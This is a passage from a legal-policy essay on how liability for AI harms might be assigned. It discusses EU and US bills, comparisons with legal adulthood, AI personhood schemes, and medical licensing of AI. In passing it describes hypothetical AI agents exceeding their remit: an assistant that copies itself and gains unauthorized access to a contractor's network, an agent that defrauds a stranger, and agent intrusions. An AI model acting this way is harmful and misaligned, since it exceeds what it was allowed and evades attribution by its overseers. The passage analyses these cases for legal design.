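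The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have helped those businesses. It would have covered fault-based claims by any victim for any damage that national law recognized. A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system and presumed carelessness if the company refused. Under certain conditions, the court could also have presumed that proven carelessness caused what the AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so business victims now depend on each country's own law.

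### California's retreat from a shield

European courts presume a defect when a company withholds evidence, while some American lawmakers have tried to reward companies for producing it. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a 2025 report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls ordinary liability a "stick" and immunity in exchange for audits and disclosure a "carrot". In principle, a company that can't lose a lawsuit over its test results has less reason to hide them, which addresses Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages testing. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) argues the opposite, that liability gives companies a financial incentive to look for risks before release.

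California's SB 813 originally offered a large incentive to have AI models and applications certified. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) analyzes a version from March 2025, under which the state's attorney general would have chosen private organizations to do the certifying. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have been an affirmative defense against any claim except one for intentional misconduct. The committee pointed out that this would protect deployers and users as well as developers, even if they were negligent.

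Supporters argued that AI changes too fast for traditional agencies and that independent experts could keep standards up to date. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised the bill for rewarding early cooperation and giving developers more predictability than lawsuits do. These are real advantages, particularly for a small company that could win a lawsuit but couldn't afford the trial.

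The committee illustrated the drawback with a company that buys certified driving software, notices serious safety problems, and puts a fleet of self-driving cars on the road anyway. One of the cars kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have recovered damages from the company or the developer. Because only intentional misconduct would have removed the protection from liability, the company would also have had a reason not to examine the software too closely.

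The certifiers would also have had little incentive to be strict, because they would have competed for customers who might prefer a lenient certifier. The attorney general could not have changed the certifiers' plans. The organization sponsoring the bill, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier. Industry groups also opposed the bill, but for other reasons. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to undefined terms such as "heightened care", and the trade group TechNet thought the bill gave industry expertise too small a role.

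The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent people suing companies, made perhaps the best argument against the shield. A company that meets good standards can already tell a jury so, and the shield therefore matters mainly when the standards weren't good enough to persuade a jury or when the jury would have made a mistake. Supporters can reply that juries do make mistakes about complicated technology, but certifiers can too, and the bill gave victims no way to challenge a certifier's mistakes.

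A complete shield from liability also removes the incentive to do more than the certificate requires. Suppose an extra safeguard would cost a certified developer $10 million and spare other people $40 million in expected harm. With the shield, the developer saves nothing by installing it. Without the shield, a developer that would be liable for the harm saves money by installing it if victims can expect to recover more than a quarter of their losses. A legislature can therefore make lawsuits considerably harder to win without removing the incentive.

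In April 2025, SB 813's author agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care. A victim could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. The presumption was very weak because anyone suing for negligence already has to produce evidence of carelessness. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which tracks the bill's versions, includes the presumption in an early digest but not in later digests.

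The version that became law on September 9, 2026 gives testing the weakest of the five effects. Under GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess AI risks. Developers don't have to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The weaker bill was also much easier to pass, with a final Assembly vote of 67 to 6 and no votes against it in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

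The enacted wording refers to whether an audit took place, but a jury will want to know what the auditor found. The audits assess a company's internal controls and processes for complying with state law, so a company could pass one with a model that scores far above any capability threshold. The law lets the company pay the auditor market rates as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. An auditor who wants to be hired again may still be lenient, as pollution auditors in Gujarat were. These weaknesses don't do much damage while the audit is only evidence, because the victim's lawyer can point them out to the jury.

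### Illinois and a shield for publishing

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), a 2026 bill, would have given developers much more protection from liability while requiring much less of them. It covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations or more than 100 million dollars' worth of compute. Developers of these models would not have been liable for "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least 1 billion dollars in property damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime for a person.

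To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before release, and publish a report summarizing its test results. It also must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The protocol had to describe the developer's own thresholds and give examples of what the developer "may" do when a model reaches them. No test result disqualified a developer, so a developer could report that its model had crossed every threshold and still meet the publication requirements.

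Test results could have affected liability only through the exception for recklessness, which usually means consciously taking an unjustified risk. Suppose a developer's report showed that its model could help a beginner make a biological weapon, and the developer released it without safeguards. A court might well call that reckless. If the tests had been too weak to reveal the ability, the developer would have been much safer from liability, so the bill gave developers an incentive to publish results from weak tests.

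Developers could also skip both documents if they didn't reasonably foresee any material difference from a model they had already evaluated in a similar way. Or they could qualify by having a similar protocol and agreeing to follow the EU's code of practice or to let a federal agency test their models. Federal testing would have involved an outside evaluator, but the bill didn't require the model to do well in those tests either.

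The shield's damage threshold was also odd. A careless developer could have owed the full amount if its agent destroyed $900 million worth of property, but nothing if the agent destroyed $1.1 billion worth. The worm in the earlier example did only millions of dollars of damage, at a user's direction, so its victims would have kept their claims.

OpenAI supported SB 3444 and Anthropic opposed it, according to Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*. OpenAI argued that the bill's approach would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology, and it hoped state laws would lead to a national framework. Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". This was a little overstated, because the bill's liability shield did not cover smaller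 harms or reckless conduct. Anthropic backed another bill, SB 3261, which combined published safety plans with liability for certain harms to children.

Two law professors whom Munis interviewed also criticized SB 3444. Anat Lior noted that liability for highly dangerous activities typically doesn't depend on the defendant's state of mind, whereas this bill would have made victims prove intent or recklessness. Gabriel Weil called the publication requirement very weak and the approach "pretty indefensible".

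A better argument for limiting liability than OpenAI's is that a company can't pay out more than it owns, and insurers may refuse to cover unlimited liability. This supports a cap combined with compulsory insurance, like the nuclear scheme Henson described, but it doesn't support excusing a company from the billions it could pay. SB 3444 put the loss on the victims, who couldn't prevent the disaster or realistically insure against all of it, and taxpayers would probably have had to help them.

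The Illinois Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026, the last action listed in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which requires outside audits. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, SB 315 and the laws in California and New York leave enforcement to the state attorney general and give victims no new right to sue.

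### Leaving errors with professionals

In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a federal bill with a narrower liability shield, the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act. It would make a developer immune from civil liability for errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, used its product to serve a client. The immunity would not cover reckless or willful misconduct.

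In exchange, the developer would have to publish the instructions that shape the model's behavior and a "model card" covering its training data, evaluation methods, performance and limits. It would also have to give professionals clear documentation of known failures and suitable uses. The model card would have to be at least as rigorous as those of the developer's peers. That standard would rise if the industry improved its testing, but it could stay low if every company tested badly.

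Like SB 3444, the RISE Act doesn't require a good score. This is easier to defend in the RISE Act, because a doctor who learns of a model's weakness can double-check its answers or choose another product. Doctors and lawyers also usually carry insurance for their mistakes, so the loss falls on someone who may be able to prevent it and can probably pay for it.

This arrangement can leave injured patients with no good claim against anyone when even a careful professional couldn't have spotted the error. Suppose a model suggests a wrong dose in 1,000 of a million prescriptions, and doctors catch 900 of these errors. Of the 100 patients who take the wrong dose, 40 had careless doctors and 60 had doctors who took reasonable care. The 40 can sue their doctors for negligence. The other 60 have no good claim against their doctors, and the immunity blocks their claim against the developer. As models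 become better than the professionals who use them, careful doctors will catch fewer of the models' remaining errors, so more patients will be in this position.

The duty to update also has a loophole. A developer that discovers a new and important way its product fails has 30 days to revise its documents. If it misses that deadline, it loses immunity for later harm caused by the failure to update. Suppose it discovers a dosing error on March 1 and tells nobody. If the error injures a patient on March 20, the developer keeps its immunity unless a court considers the silence reckless. A patient injured on April 10 could sue if a timely warning would have prevented the injury. Since the 30 days start only when the developer discovers a problem or deploys a new version, a developer that stops testing after release may never have to update anything. A duty to retest on a fixed schedule would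 close this loophole.

### Liability that depends on the harm

Other proposals don't use test scores to decide who pays. The companion to the product liability bill, also from the Future of Life Institute (2026), would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm from their models, so victims wouldn't have to prove negligence or a defect. In its summary of the bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that victims can't prove what happened inside a company's laboratory. Strict liability avoids giving developers a reason to lower a test score, but it doesn't ensure that they can pay for a catastrophe.

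The AI LEAD Act, a bipartisan federal bill, more directly addresses the ability to pay. It would apply product liability to AI systems. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* explains that a deployer could ask the court to dismiss it from a case if the developer is available and solvent. A hospital could thus leave the case if the developer can pay, but not if the developer is bankrupt. The bill would also apply to harm from before its enactment if the victim sued afterward. The law firm warns that this raises questions of fairness. Applying the bill to past harm also can't deter conduct that is already over.

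After the intrusions by OpenAI's agents, several members of Congress turned to harm caused specifically by agents. In *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, Graham (2026) reported on October 1 that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy had introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The act would most obviously help victims like Hugging Face, which had no contract covering what happened to it.

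Another approach uses tests to decide whether a developer may release a model. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September 2026 that combined a duty of care with a federal power to block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a bipartisan bill on November 19 and then a full draft, the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. The commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Separately, developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties.

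This division of labor suits the evidence about tests. If government testers wrongly flag a model, its developer loses time and sales but can fix the model or present better results. People harmed by a model that was wrongly cleared can still sue. The draft's liability rule might not cover the worm's victims, because the model did what its user wanted. They would then have to rely on negligence. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider the draft's biggest problem.

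A developer whose model passed the government's tests would cite the result in court. Congress could treat the result as evidence, as California does with audits, or let it block the claim. Hashim and colleagues describe two rival bills, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, that rely on independent verification organizations instead of government testers. If a company can choose and pay the organization that tests its model, there is even less reason to let a passing result end a lawsuit.

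## Adulthood as a legal threshold

Lawmakers mainly use the age of majority, which is 18 in most countries, to decide when a person's growing ability should change who is responsible. At that age, people become able to sign binding contracts, and their parents lose authority over them and usually no longer have to support them.

People are legal persons long before they turn 18. A newborn can own property, and an injured neighbor can sue a ten-year-old. American parents usually aren't liable for a child's wrongs just because they are the parents, although they can be liable for poor supervision, and many states make them pay limited sums for deliberate damage. French law makes parents pay for damage by a minor child even if they supervised the child well. That liability ends when the child turns 18, so the birthday relieves French parents of much more responsibility than American parents.

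Lawmakers use age as a stand-in for maturity because age is quick to prove with a birth certificate and people can't study for it or put it off. Testing everyone's maturity would cost far more, and someone would have to choose the questions. Some US states once required voters to pass literacy tests, which Southern officials used to turn away Black citizens until Congress banned the tests. Age is hard to prove mainly when someone has no papers. Officials assessing a young asylum seeker may rely on interviews or on X-rays of teeth and wrists, which can be wrong by a couple of years.

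An age limit can also outlast the reason for it. By a common account, England set the age of adulthood at 21 in the Middle Ages because young men needed that long to grow strong enough to fight in heavy armor. The age didn't fall to 18 until 1970.

### Several ages, and tests of the individual

Few countries use one age for all legal purposes. Most Americans can get a driver's license before 18 but can't buy alcohol until 21. Some decisions legally depend on a test of the individual instead of age.

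The best-known test comes from the House of Lords' decision in *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority and another* (1985). Victoria Gillick, who had daughters, challenged government guidance that let doctors prescribe contraception to girls under 16 without their parents' consent, and lost three to two. Lord Scarman held that the parents' right to decide gives way once a child has "sufficient understanding and intelligence" to make the decision. The MDU, a British organization that defends doctors in legal disputes, says in its guidance *Gillick competence* that this depends on the child and the decision. A 14-year-old might understand a prescription for the pill but not an operation whose risks are decades away.

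English law still uses a fixed age where possible. A statute lets 16- and 17-year-olds consent to treatment, so doctors need the *Gillick* test only for younger children. Judges later decided they could override even a competent child's refusal of lifesaving treatment. The child may understand refusal as well as consent, but a mistaken refusal can cause her death, which is irreversible.

Emancipation, which frees a minor from parental control early, also depends on an individual test. Under California's Family Code, minors must be at least 14, live apart from their parents with the parents' consent or acquiescence, manage their own finances and have a lawful income. Ventura County Superior Court adds in its guide for applicants that emancipation must be good for the minor. These are mostly facts about how the minor already lives, so the judge can assess them without giving the minor an exam.

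Under the California Family Code (2009), emancipation ends the parents' vicarious liability for the minor's wrongs and their right to the minor's earnings. It does not end liability under the state's Vehicle Code, so an adult who signed a minor's application for a driver's license, for example, can still owe money after a crash.

### Reasoning matures before self-control

In 2009 the psychologist Laurence Steinberg and colleagues published a study of 935 Americans aged 10 to 30. Basic thinking skills such as memory and verbal fluency reached adult levels at about 16. Psychosocial maturity, which includes controlling impulses and resisting peer pressure, kept developing after 18.

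The study partly defended the American Psychological Association. The association had told the US Supreme Court in an abortion case that adolescents could decide as well as adults, and later argued in a death penalty case that they were less mature. Steinberg and colleagues replied that both claims could be true. A girl considering an abortion usually has time to think and adults to consult, whereas teenagers often commit crimes on impulse and in front of friends.

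*Adolescents’ Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity* (Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues, 2019) repeated the work with more than 5,200 people of the same ages in 11 countries. Participants spent two hours on tests, which measured thinking skills with tasks such as repeating digits backward. To measure psychosocial maturity, the study had them play a gambling game, choose between small early rewards and larger later ones, solve a puzzle that rewards planning before the first move, and answer questions about peer pressure.

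Thinking skills rose steeply until about 16 and then leveled off in every country except Jordan. Psychosocial maturity rose steadily across the whole age range in the combined sample, but this pattern varied much more between countries. Kenya and Jordan showed no significant age trend, and in Colombia scores fell after the mid-20s. In *Coming of Age*, a dissertation on the same project, Icenogle (2018) found that self-control matured as early as reasoning or earlier in some countries, and concluded that the policy lessons outside the United States were unclear. The 2019 study recruited only in cities, compared different people at each age, and used tasks much calmer than the situations in which teenagers get into trouble.

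Age is a poor guide to any one person's self-control. In the combined sample, age explained about 9% of the variation in psychosocial maturity (a correlation of about 0.3). If age and maturity both followed bell curves, the older of two random people would be more mature only about 60% of the time. *Introducing an adolescent cognitive maturity index* followed 141 children through adolescence and found that boys in advanced puberty had weaker self-control and took more risks than others of the same age.

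Icenogle and colleagues recommend two legal ages. The lower one, perhaps 16, would apply to decisions that people can make without time pressure, strong emotion or coercion. The higher one, 18 or above, would apply where those pressures may distort judgment. They add that science should inform these ages but not determine them.

### A line that admits its mistakes

In the death penalty case, *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court ended executions for crimes committed before age 18. The decision came before both of these studies, but the majority cited earlier work by Steinberg. The majority found that teenagers are more reckless than adults, more open to outside pressure and less settled in character. It also doubted that the threat of execution deters them, since few weigh risks and benefits carefully enough for it to matter.

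Missouri wanted jurors to consider each defendant's maturity individually. The Supreme Court answered that a brutal crime could overwhelm any evidence of immaturity, and that Simmons's own prosecutor had cited his youth as a reason to sentence him to death. Even expert psychologists have trouble telling passing immaturity from permanent depravity. Psychiatric rules at the time barred diagnosing anyone under 18 with antisocial personality disorder, so the majority saw no reason to trust jurors with a graver judgment.

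The majority admitted that some people under 18 are already more mature than some adults will ever be, but wrote that "a line must be drawn". Simmons himself may have been a hard case, since he was 17, had planned the murder, and had told friends they could get away with it because they were minors. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who dissented, thought juries could take a defendant's youth into account case by case.

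*Roper* bars the death penalty for anyone who was under 18 at the time of the crime, but it does not require death for anyone older, so a jury can still spare an immature 19-year-old. Missouri could still imprison Simmons for life. The majority accepted some undeserved leniency to avoid executions that nobody could undo. A fixed capability score that makes a developer strictly liable is harder to defend this way, because a wrong award of damages is much less serious than a wrongful execution and an appeals court can sometimes reverse it.

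### Children who drive motorboats

American negligence law normally compares a child's conduct with that of a careful child of the same age, intelligence and experience. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* makes an exception for dangerous activities that are characteristic of adults. A child who takes part in one has to be as careful as an adult.

Minnesota's highest court applied this rule in 1961 to a 12-year-old driving a motorboat. It reasoned that other people can't tell whether a child is driving an approaching boat, and usually couldn't protect themselves even if they knew. In 1979 Washington's highest court treated a 13-year-old on a snowmobile the same way. But in 1976 New Jersey's highest court judged a 17-year-old beginner on skis by the standard for children, because skiing is not mainly an adult activity.

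The rule applies regardless of the child's ability. The victim of the boating accident didn't have to show that the boy could drive as well as an adult, and the boy couldn't excuse himself by showing that he drove as well as most 12-year-olds.

### An age of majority for AI

The comparison with AI can be stated as an argument. Once children are capable enough, they are responsible for their own acts and their parents no longer are. AI systems also become more capable, and tests can measure the increase. So when a system's score crosses a set threshold, the system should be responsible for its own acts and its developer should be responsible for less.

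People become legal adults at 18 without taking a test. Age is only loosely related to maturity, but officials can establish it almost exactly. A capability score is closer to what matters legally, but a developer can lower it by arranging a weak test, whereas people can't change their date of birth. Families also know in advance when a child will turn 18, while a model's ability can rise suddenly when someone releases a better toolkit.

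Training compute is more like age, because officials can count it fairly easily and it is only a rough guide to ability. It differs from age in that developers choose how much to use and its relation to ability changes quickly. The same amount of compute now produces far more ability than it did a few years ago, whereas an 18-year-old today is probably about as mature as one was in 1985.

An 18-year-old can also bear the consequences of being responsible. She can earn money to pay damages, worry about a lawsuit and go to prison. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that no AI system has yet received legal personhood and that "you cannot put an AI system in jail". When Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a grieving customer about fares, the airline argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and made the airline pay.

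The argument would also reduce a developer's responsibility as its model becomes more capable, whereas most AI proposals would increase it. Parents answer for less as a child grows up because they have less control. But however capable a model becomes, a developer that runs it on its own servers can still retrain it, restrict it or switch it off. Greater ability then makes the model more dangerous without reducing the developer's control, which is a reason to make the developer answer for more.

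A developer that lets people download its model chooses to give up control of it. Ramakrishnan points out that the developer would then no longer be vicariously liable, just as a charity that gives a wayward youth job training isn't liable for his later wrongs. He thinks people harmed by such a model should still be able to sue a developer that released it carelessly. Similarly, parents who carelessly let a child have a gun are liable for their own conduct, not only for the child's.

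### Making the AI itself liable

The strongest case for giving AI systems some legal personality rests on the difficulty of tracing a harm to a particular system, not on whether the systems resemble teenagers or are conscious. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine someone who lets an AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults other companies' models. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defense contractor's network without permission. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one approved the connection or on whose behalf.

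Arbel and colleagues want the law to trace every AI action to a person, but they don't think that is enough. The person may be bankrupt, abroad or dead. Even a careful owner can't check every decision an agent makes without losing the benefit of having one. They compare the agent to a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a killing spree. They argue that Wal-Mart should be liable if it could easily have prevented the killings, but that it would be perverse if *only* Wal-Mart could be liable, since the employee could have chosen not to kill anyone.

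Ramakrishnan gives an example that supports their case, although he would prefer to fix the problem with negligence law. An agent shopping for party supplies starts an unrelated conversation with a stranger and defrauds him. Because the fraud had nothing to do with the agent's task, the user and the developer probably wouldn't be liable under ordinary vicarious liability. If both had also been careful, the stranger might have nobody to sue.

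Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts and defend lawsuits in its own name. It would act through a secure digital certificate that links each action to the company and its owners. Agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, so the agents running an A-corp would have a reason to avoid paying damages and to supervise other agents closely. Badly run A-corps would eventually run out of money. Owners could still be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

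This may not require a new kind of company. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites the law professor Shawn Bayern, who argues that statutes on limited liability companies already allow an algorithm to direct one.

The case is strongest for agents whose owners nobody can find. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) compares them to ships. If a ship's owners don't answer a claim in court, the court can have the ship seized and sold to pay it. A court could similarly seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software. Roman law offers another precedent. Slaves were property, but a master could let a slave trade with a separate fund, and the slave's creditors could sue the master up to the fund's value. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a history of legal personality, concludes that lawmakers could create corporate structures for AI if necessary, as long as any limit on liability is transparent and follows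 the rules for other companies.

A common objection to holding an AI liable is that it may have no money. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) warns that victims could be left suing "assetless AI defendants" while the companies that profited escape liability. A court can sell a seized ship to pay claims, but it could not raise money by selling a copy of a model that anyone can download for free.

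Separate liability could also weaken the developer's incentive to be careful. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of causing a 50 million dollar loss, and a 300,000 dollar safeguard would halve that chance. A developer liable for the whole loss would install the safeguard because it cuts expected damages by 500,000 dollars. If the developer could instead put the agent into a separate company with assets of 1 million dollars and owe nothing more, the safeguard would save it only 10,000 dollars, so it would have no financial reason to install it. Compulsory insurance for the full 50 million dollars would restore the incentive if the insurer could see the safeguard and lowered the premium accordingly.

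It is also unclear how well damages would deter the agents. An agent that exists for twenty minutes to finish one task has little to lose, and one that expects to lose a lawsuit might spend its money beforehand. An agent trying to break into a network could avoid using its certificate, so A-corps would help only if agents had trouble operating without one. Competition might eventually weed out reckless A-corps, but they would harm some people first.

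So far, lawmakers have mostly sided with the critics. *Operational Agency* (2026) reports that in 2019 a European Commission expert group advised against separate legal personality for AI. The paper proposes instead to trace fault to the people whose choices a system carries out. Idaho and Utah have ruled out AI personhood by statute, and a model bill from the Future of Life Institute would do the same.

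None of these schemes needs a capability threshold. A company becomes a legal person when somebody files the paperwork, and an A-corp could become one the same way, regardless of how capable its AI managers were. The most defensible version also adds a defendant while keeping the developer liable, whereas the comparison with adulthood suggests a transfer of responsibility.

### What carries over to AI

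The motorboat rule is the most useful part of the comparison. If a company uses an AI agent to prescribe drugs or move customers' money, a court could judge the agent's work by the standard for a competent person in that job. The company couldn't excuse a mistake by citing the model's low test score or calling the product experimental. Patients, like people in other boats, often can't tell who or what is in control. The rule also gives nobody a reason to manipulate a test score. Unlike the boy in the boat, the agent can't be the defendant, so the company has to pay. The Rhode Island bill would have applied a similar human standard to AI conduct and made the developer liable.

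The research on maturity is a reason not to give a model more freedom based on ability alone. A test of memory and verbal fluency would classify many 16-year-olds as adults, although their self-control is still developing. Similarly, a model can score well on medical questions and still act rashly when a user pressures it. A law that reduces a developer's responsibility because its model is competent should therefore also require evidence of how the model behaves. As with *Gillick* competence, that evidence should concern the particular task. Such evidence matters less for a rule about dangerous capabilities, because a model that can build a weapon may need safeguards even if it almost always refuses to.

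Emancipation law suggests what a developer should have to give up before its liability passes to an AI system. To be emancipated in California, a minor must have an income and manage it, and the parents lose both their control over the minor and their claim to the minor's earnings. By the same reasoning, the AI system would need enough money or insurance to cover the harm it might plausibly do, and the developer would have to stop controlling it and stop profiting from its work. Few developers are likely to accept those terms to escape liability.

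## Professional licenses and the authorization of self-driving cars

A professional license is a closer model for a capability trigger than adulthood is, because doctors have to pass several tests before a state lets them practice alone, while people become adults without taking any. The authorization of self-driving cars is closer still, because British law provides for an official finding about what a car can do and then changes who is responsible for its driving.

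### What a medical license adds to an examination

American doctors take the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) in three parts. Most states also require at least a year of hospital training, supervised by senior doctors who can correct the trainees' mistakes. A state board then checks each applicant's criminal record and honesty. Licensed doctors usually have to keep studying, and the board can investigate complaints against them, put them on probation or take away their licenses. Some states also require malpractice insurance so that injured patients can collect compensation.

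A medical license is broad enough to allow a new family doctor to attempt brain surgery. Hospitals prevent this by deciding which procedures each doctor may perform there, and insurers may refuse to cover work outside a doctor's training.

A license lets a doctor do things that would otherwise be a crime, but it doesn't protect her from lawsuits. If she injures a patient, the court asks whether she took the care that a reasonable doctor in her field would have taken, and a high examination score is not a defense. Some responsibility shifts from the hospital to her when she finishes her training and opens her own practice, because the hospital no longer employs her. If she stays on as an employee, the hospital remains liable for her mistakes however well she scored.

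Even the lack of a license once mattered little in a suit for damages. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a woman became paralyzed after treatment by a New York chiropractor who had no medical license. The state's highest court held that the missing license was not evidence of careless treatment, so she had to prove that he lacked the necessary skill or care. The legislature later made unlicensed practice of medicine evidence of negligence that the defendant can rebut, but New York law does not give licensed practitioners immunity.

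### Whether examinations predict good work

The best-known evidence on medical examinations is a 2014 study by John Norcini and colleagues of about 61,000 Pennsylvania hospital stays for heart attacks or heart failure, all under doctors who had trained abroad. After adjusting for how sick the patients were and for differences between hospitals, each extra point on one part of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) was associated with a 0.2% lower death rate, and a standard deviation of about 20 points with a rate about 4% lower. If 100 of every 1,000 such patients died under doctors with average scores, about 96 would die under doctors who scored one standard deviation higher.

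That difference is small for one patient but large across a country, and it may not be causal. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* notes that Norcini and colleagues implied a causal link without discussing one directly, and they acknowledged that nobody can randomly assign patients to doctors for such a study. The British study found that doctors who did badly in two postgraduate examinations were more likely to face sanctions later. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* found that differences between hospitals accounted for 12% of the variation in patients' likelihood of dying and differences between doctors for 5%, so an examination score can explain at most part of that 5%.

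Unprofessional behavior during training also predicts later disciplinary action. In 2005 Maxine Papadakis and colleagues compared 235 disciplined graduates of three medical schools with similar graduates whom no board had disciplined. The odds of unprofessional behavior in medical school were three times as high in the disciplined group. A licensing board therefore has good reason to look at an applicant's record as well as her exam score. The same distinction between what someone can do and how she tends to behave applies to AI.

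These studies help show that higher scores are associated with better work, but they can't show where the pass mark should be, because doctors who fail don't get to practice and nobody knows how their patients would have done. *The impact of large scale licensing examinations in highly developed countries*, a systematic review, found that much of the evidence relates examination results to other variables, including other examinations. Students who do well in medical school also do well on licensing tests, for example, but this is little evidence of how their patients will do.

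Bar admission shows most clearly that a pass mark is a choice. About 40 US states and territories have used the same Uniform Bar Examination, which is scored out of 400. In 2025 Minnesota required 260 points, New York 266 and Texas 270, so a score of 265 was enough in Minnesota but not in the other two states.

Researchers disagree about whether a higher pass mark protects clients. Robert Anderson and Derek Muller, in *The High Cost of Lowering the Bar* (2019), estimated that California lawyers with lower bar exam scores were more likely to face discipline later in their careers. *Examining the California Cut Score* (2020) compared states and found no sign that those with higher pass marks had less misconduct. Both could be right, because a state's discipline rate also depends on how hard its regulators look for misconduct. Even with decades of test data, then, setting the threshold for a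 capability trigger would still require judgment.

### When an AI passes the same examination

OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 298 on the Uniform Bar Examination in 2023, above every state's pass mark. Yet in *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Matthew Dahl and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave false answers at least 58% of the time when asked specific questions about randomly chosen federal cases. Few lawyers could answer such questions from memory either, but a lawyer would normally realize she didn't know the answer and look the case up. Newer models are much better at this, but nobody could have learned about the problem from GPT-4's exam score.

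Examiners leave many abilities untested because nearly every human candidate has them. A medical student who can choose the right drug for heart failure can usually also examine patients and notice when one looks frightened. A model may be able to choose the drug without having the other abilities, so its score supports fewer conclusions. The examination may measure one thing in people and another in models, which is a problem of construct validity. The model may also have seen the questions in training, as with SWE-bench Verified.

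The link Norcini and colleagues found between scores and deaths likewise concerns doctors. A doctor who scores two standard deviations above the average might have a death rate about 8% lower than average. Nobody can infer the same about a model with the same score, because the study included no models.

A model's mistakes also spread differently from those of human professionals. If each of 1,000 doctors has an independent 1% chance of holding a dangerous false belief about a drug, about 10 will hold it, and colleagues or pharmacists may notice that they prescribe differently. If one model with the same 1% chance replaces all 1,000 doctors, there is a 99% chance that no patient is harmed and a 1% chance that every patient who needs the drug is at risk. The expected harm is the same, but the single model is much harder to insure.

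This weakness comes from applying a test designed for people to a model. It doesn't mean that models are harder to test than doctors. A developer can run each new version on 10,000 past cases before releasing it, far more than any doctor would agree to be examined on.

### Licensing clinical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) mostly regulates medical AI as a device. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) says the agency has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools this way, mainly for narrow tasks. A language model that can discuss any symptom fits that system badly, so the paper suggests licensing it like a clinician. CHLPI's *FDA approval for AI isn't working* explains that a developer would get a license for its base model. The licensing authority would decide which kinds of work the model may do and set minimum performance levels for each.

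Besides the test, their proposal would create "digital boards" that would take complaints and could put a system on probation, order changes or revoke its license. A public database would list disciplined systems. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* includes a table from the proposal that assigns liability. The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable under a restricted license or for riskier work. As a system gains autonomy, for example in low-risk work, liability would pass to the developer.

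This proposal is one of the few that would make the developer more responsible because its model performs well. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because a doctor who no longer reviews each decision can't catch the model's errors. The proposal is roughly the opposite of the RISE Act, which would leave the professional responsible for errors. But the trigger is the autonomy that the license allows, and a test score is only one of the reasons for granting it. If a hospital let the model work unsupervised without permission, a good test score would be a poor reason to excuse the hospital.

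Other supporters would make restrictions harder to impose. The Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026) would require a supermajority vote for any rule that narrows what medical AI may do, so that doctors can't use the rules to protect their own business. That worry has some basis, since professions do use licensing to keep out competitors. But the supermajority requirement would also slow a regulator's response when problems emerge, which is when a license is most useful.

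### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has already let AI prescribe drugs, without creating an AI license. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree to relax existing rules for one company for a limited time, if the agency that regulates the industry also agrees. The first prescribing pilot, with the company Doctronic, began in January 2026 and covers only renewals. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). They contain a rough equivalent of each part of a medical license:

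| Part of a medical license | Equivalent in the Doctronic pilot |
|---|---|
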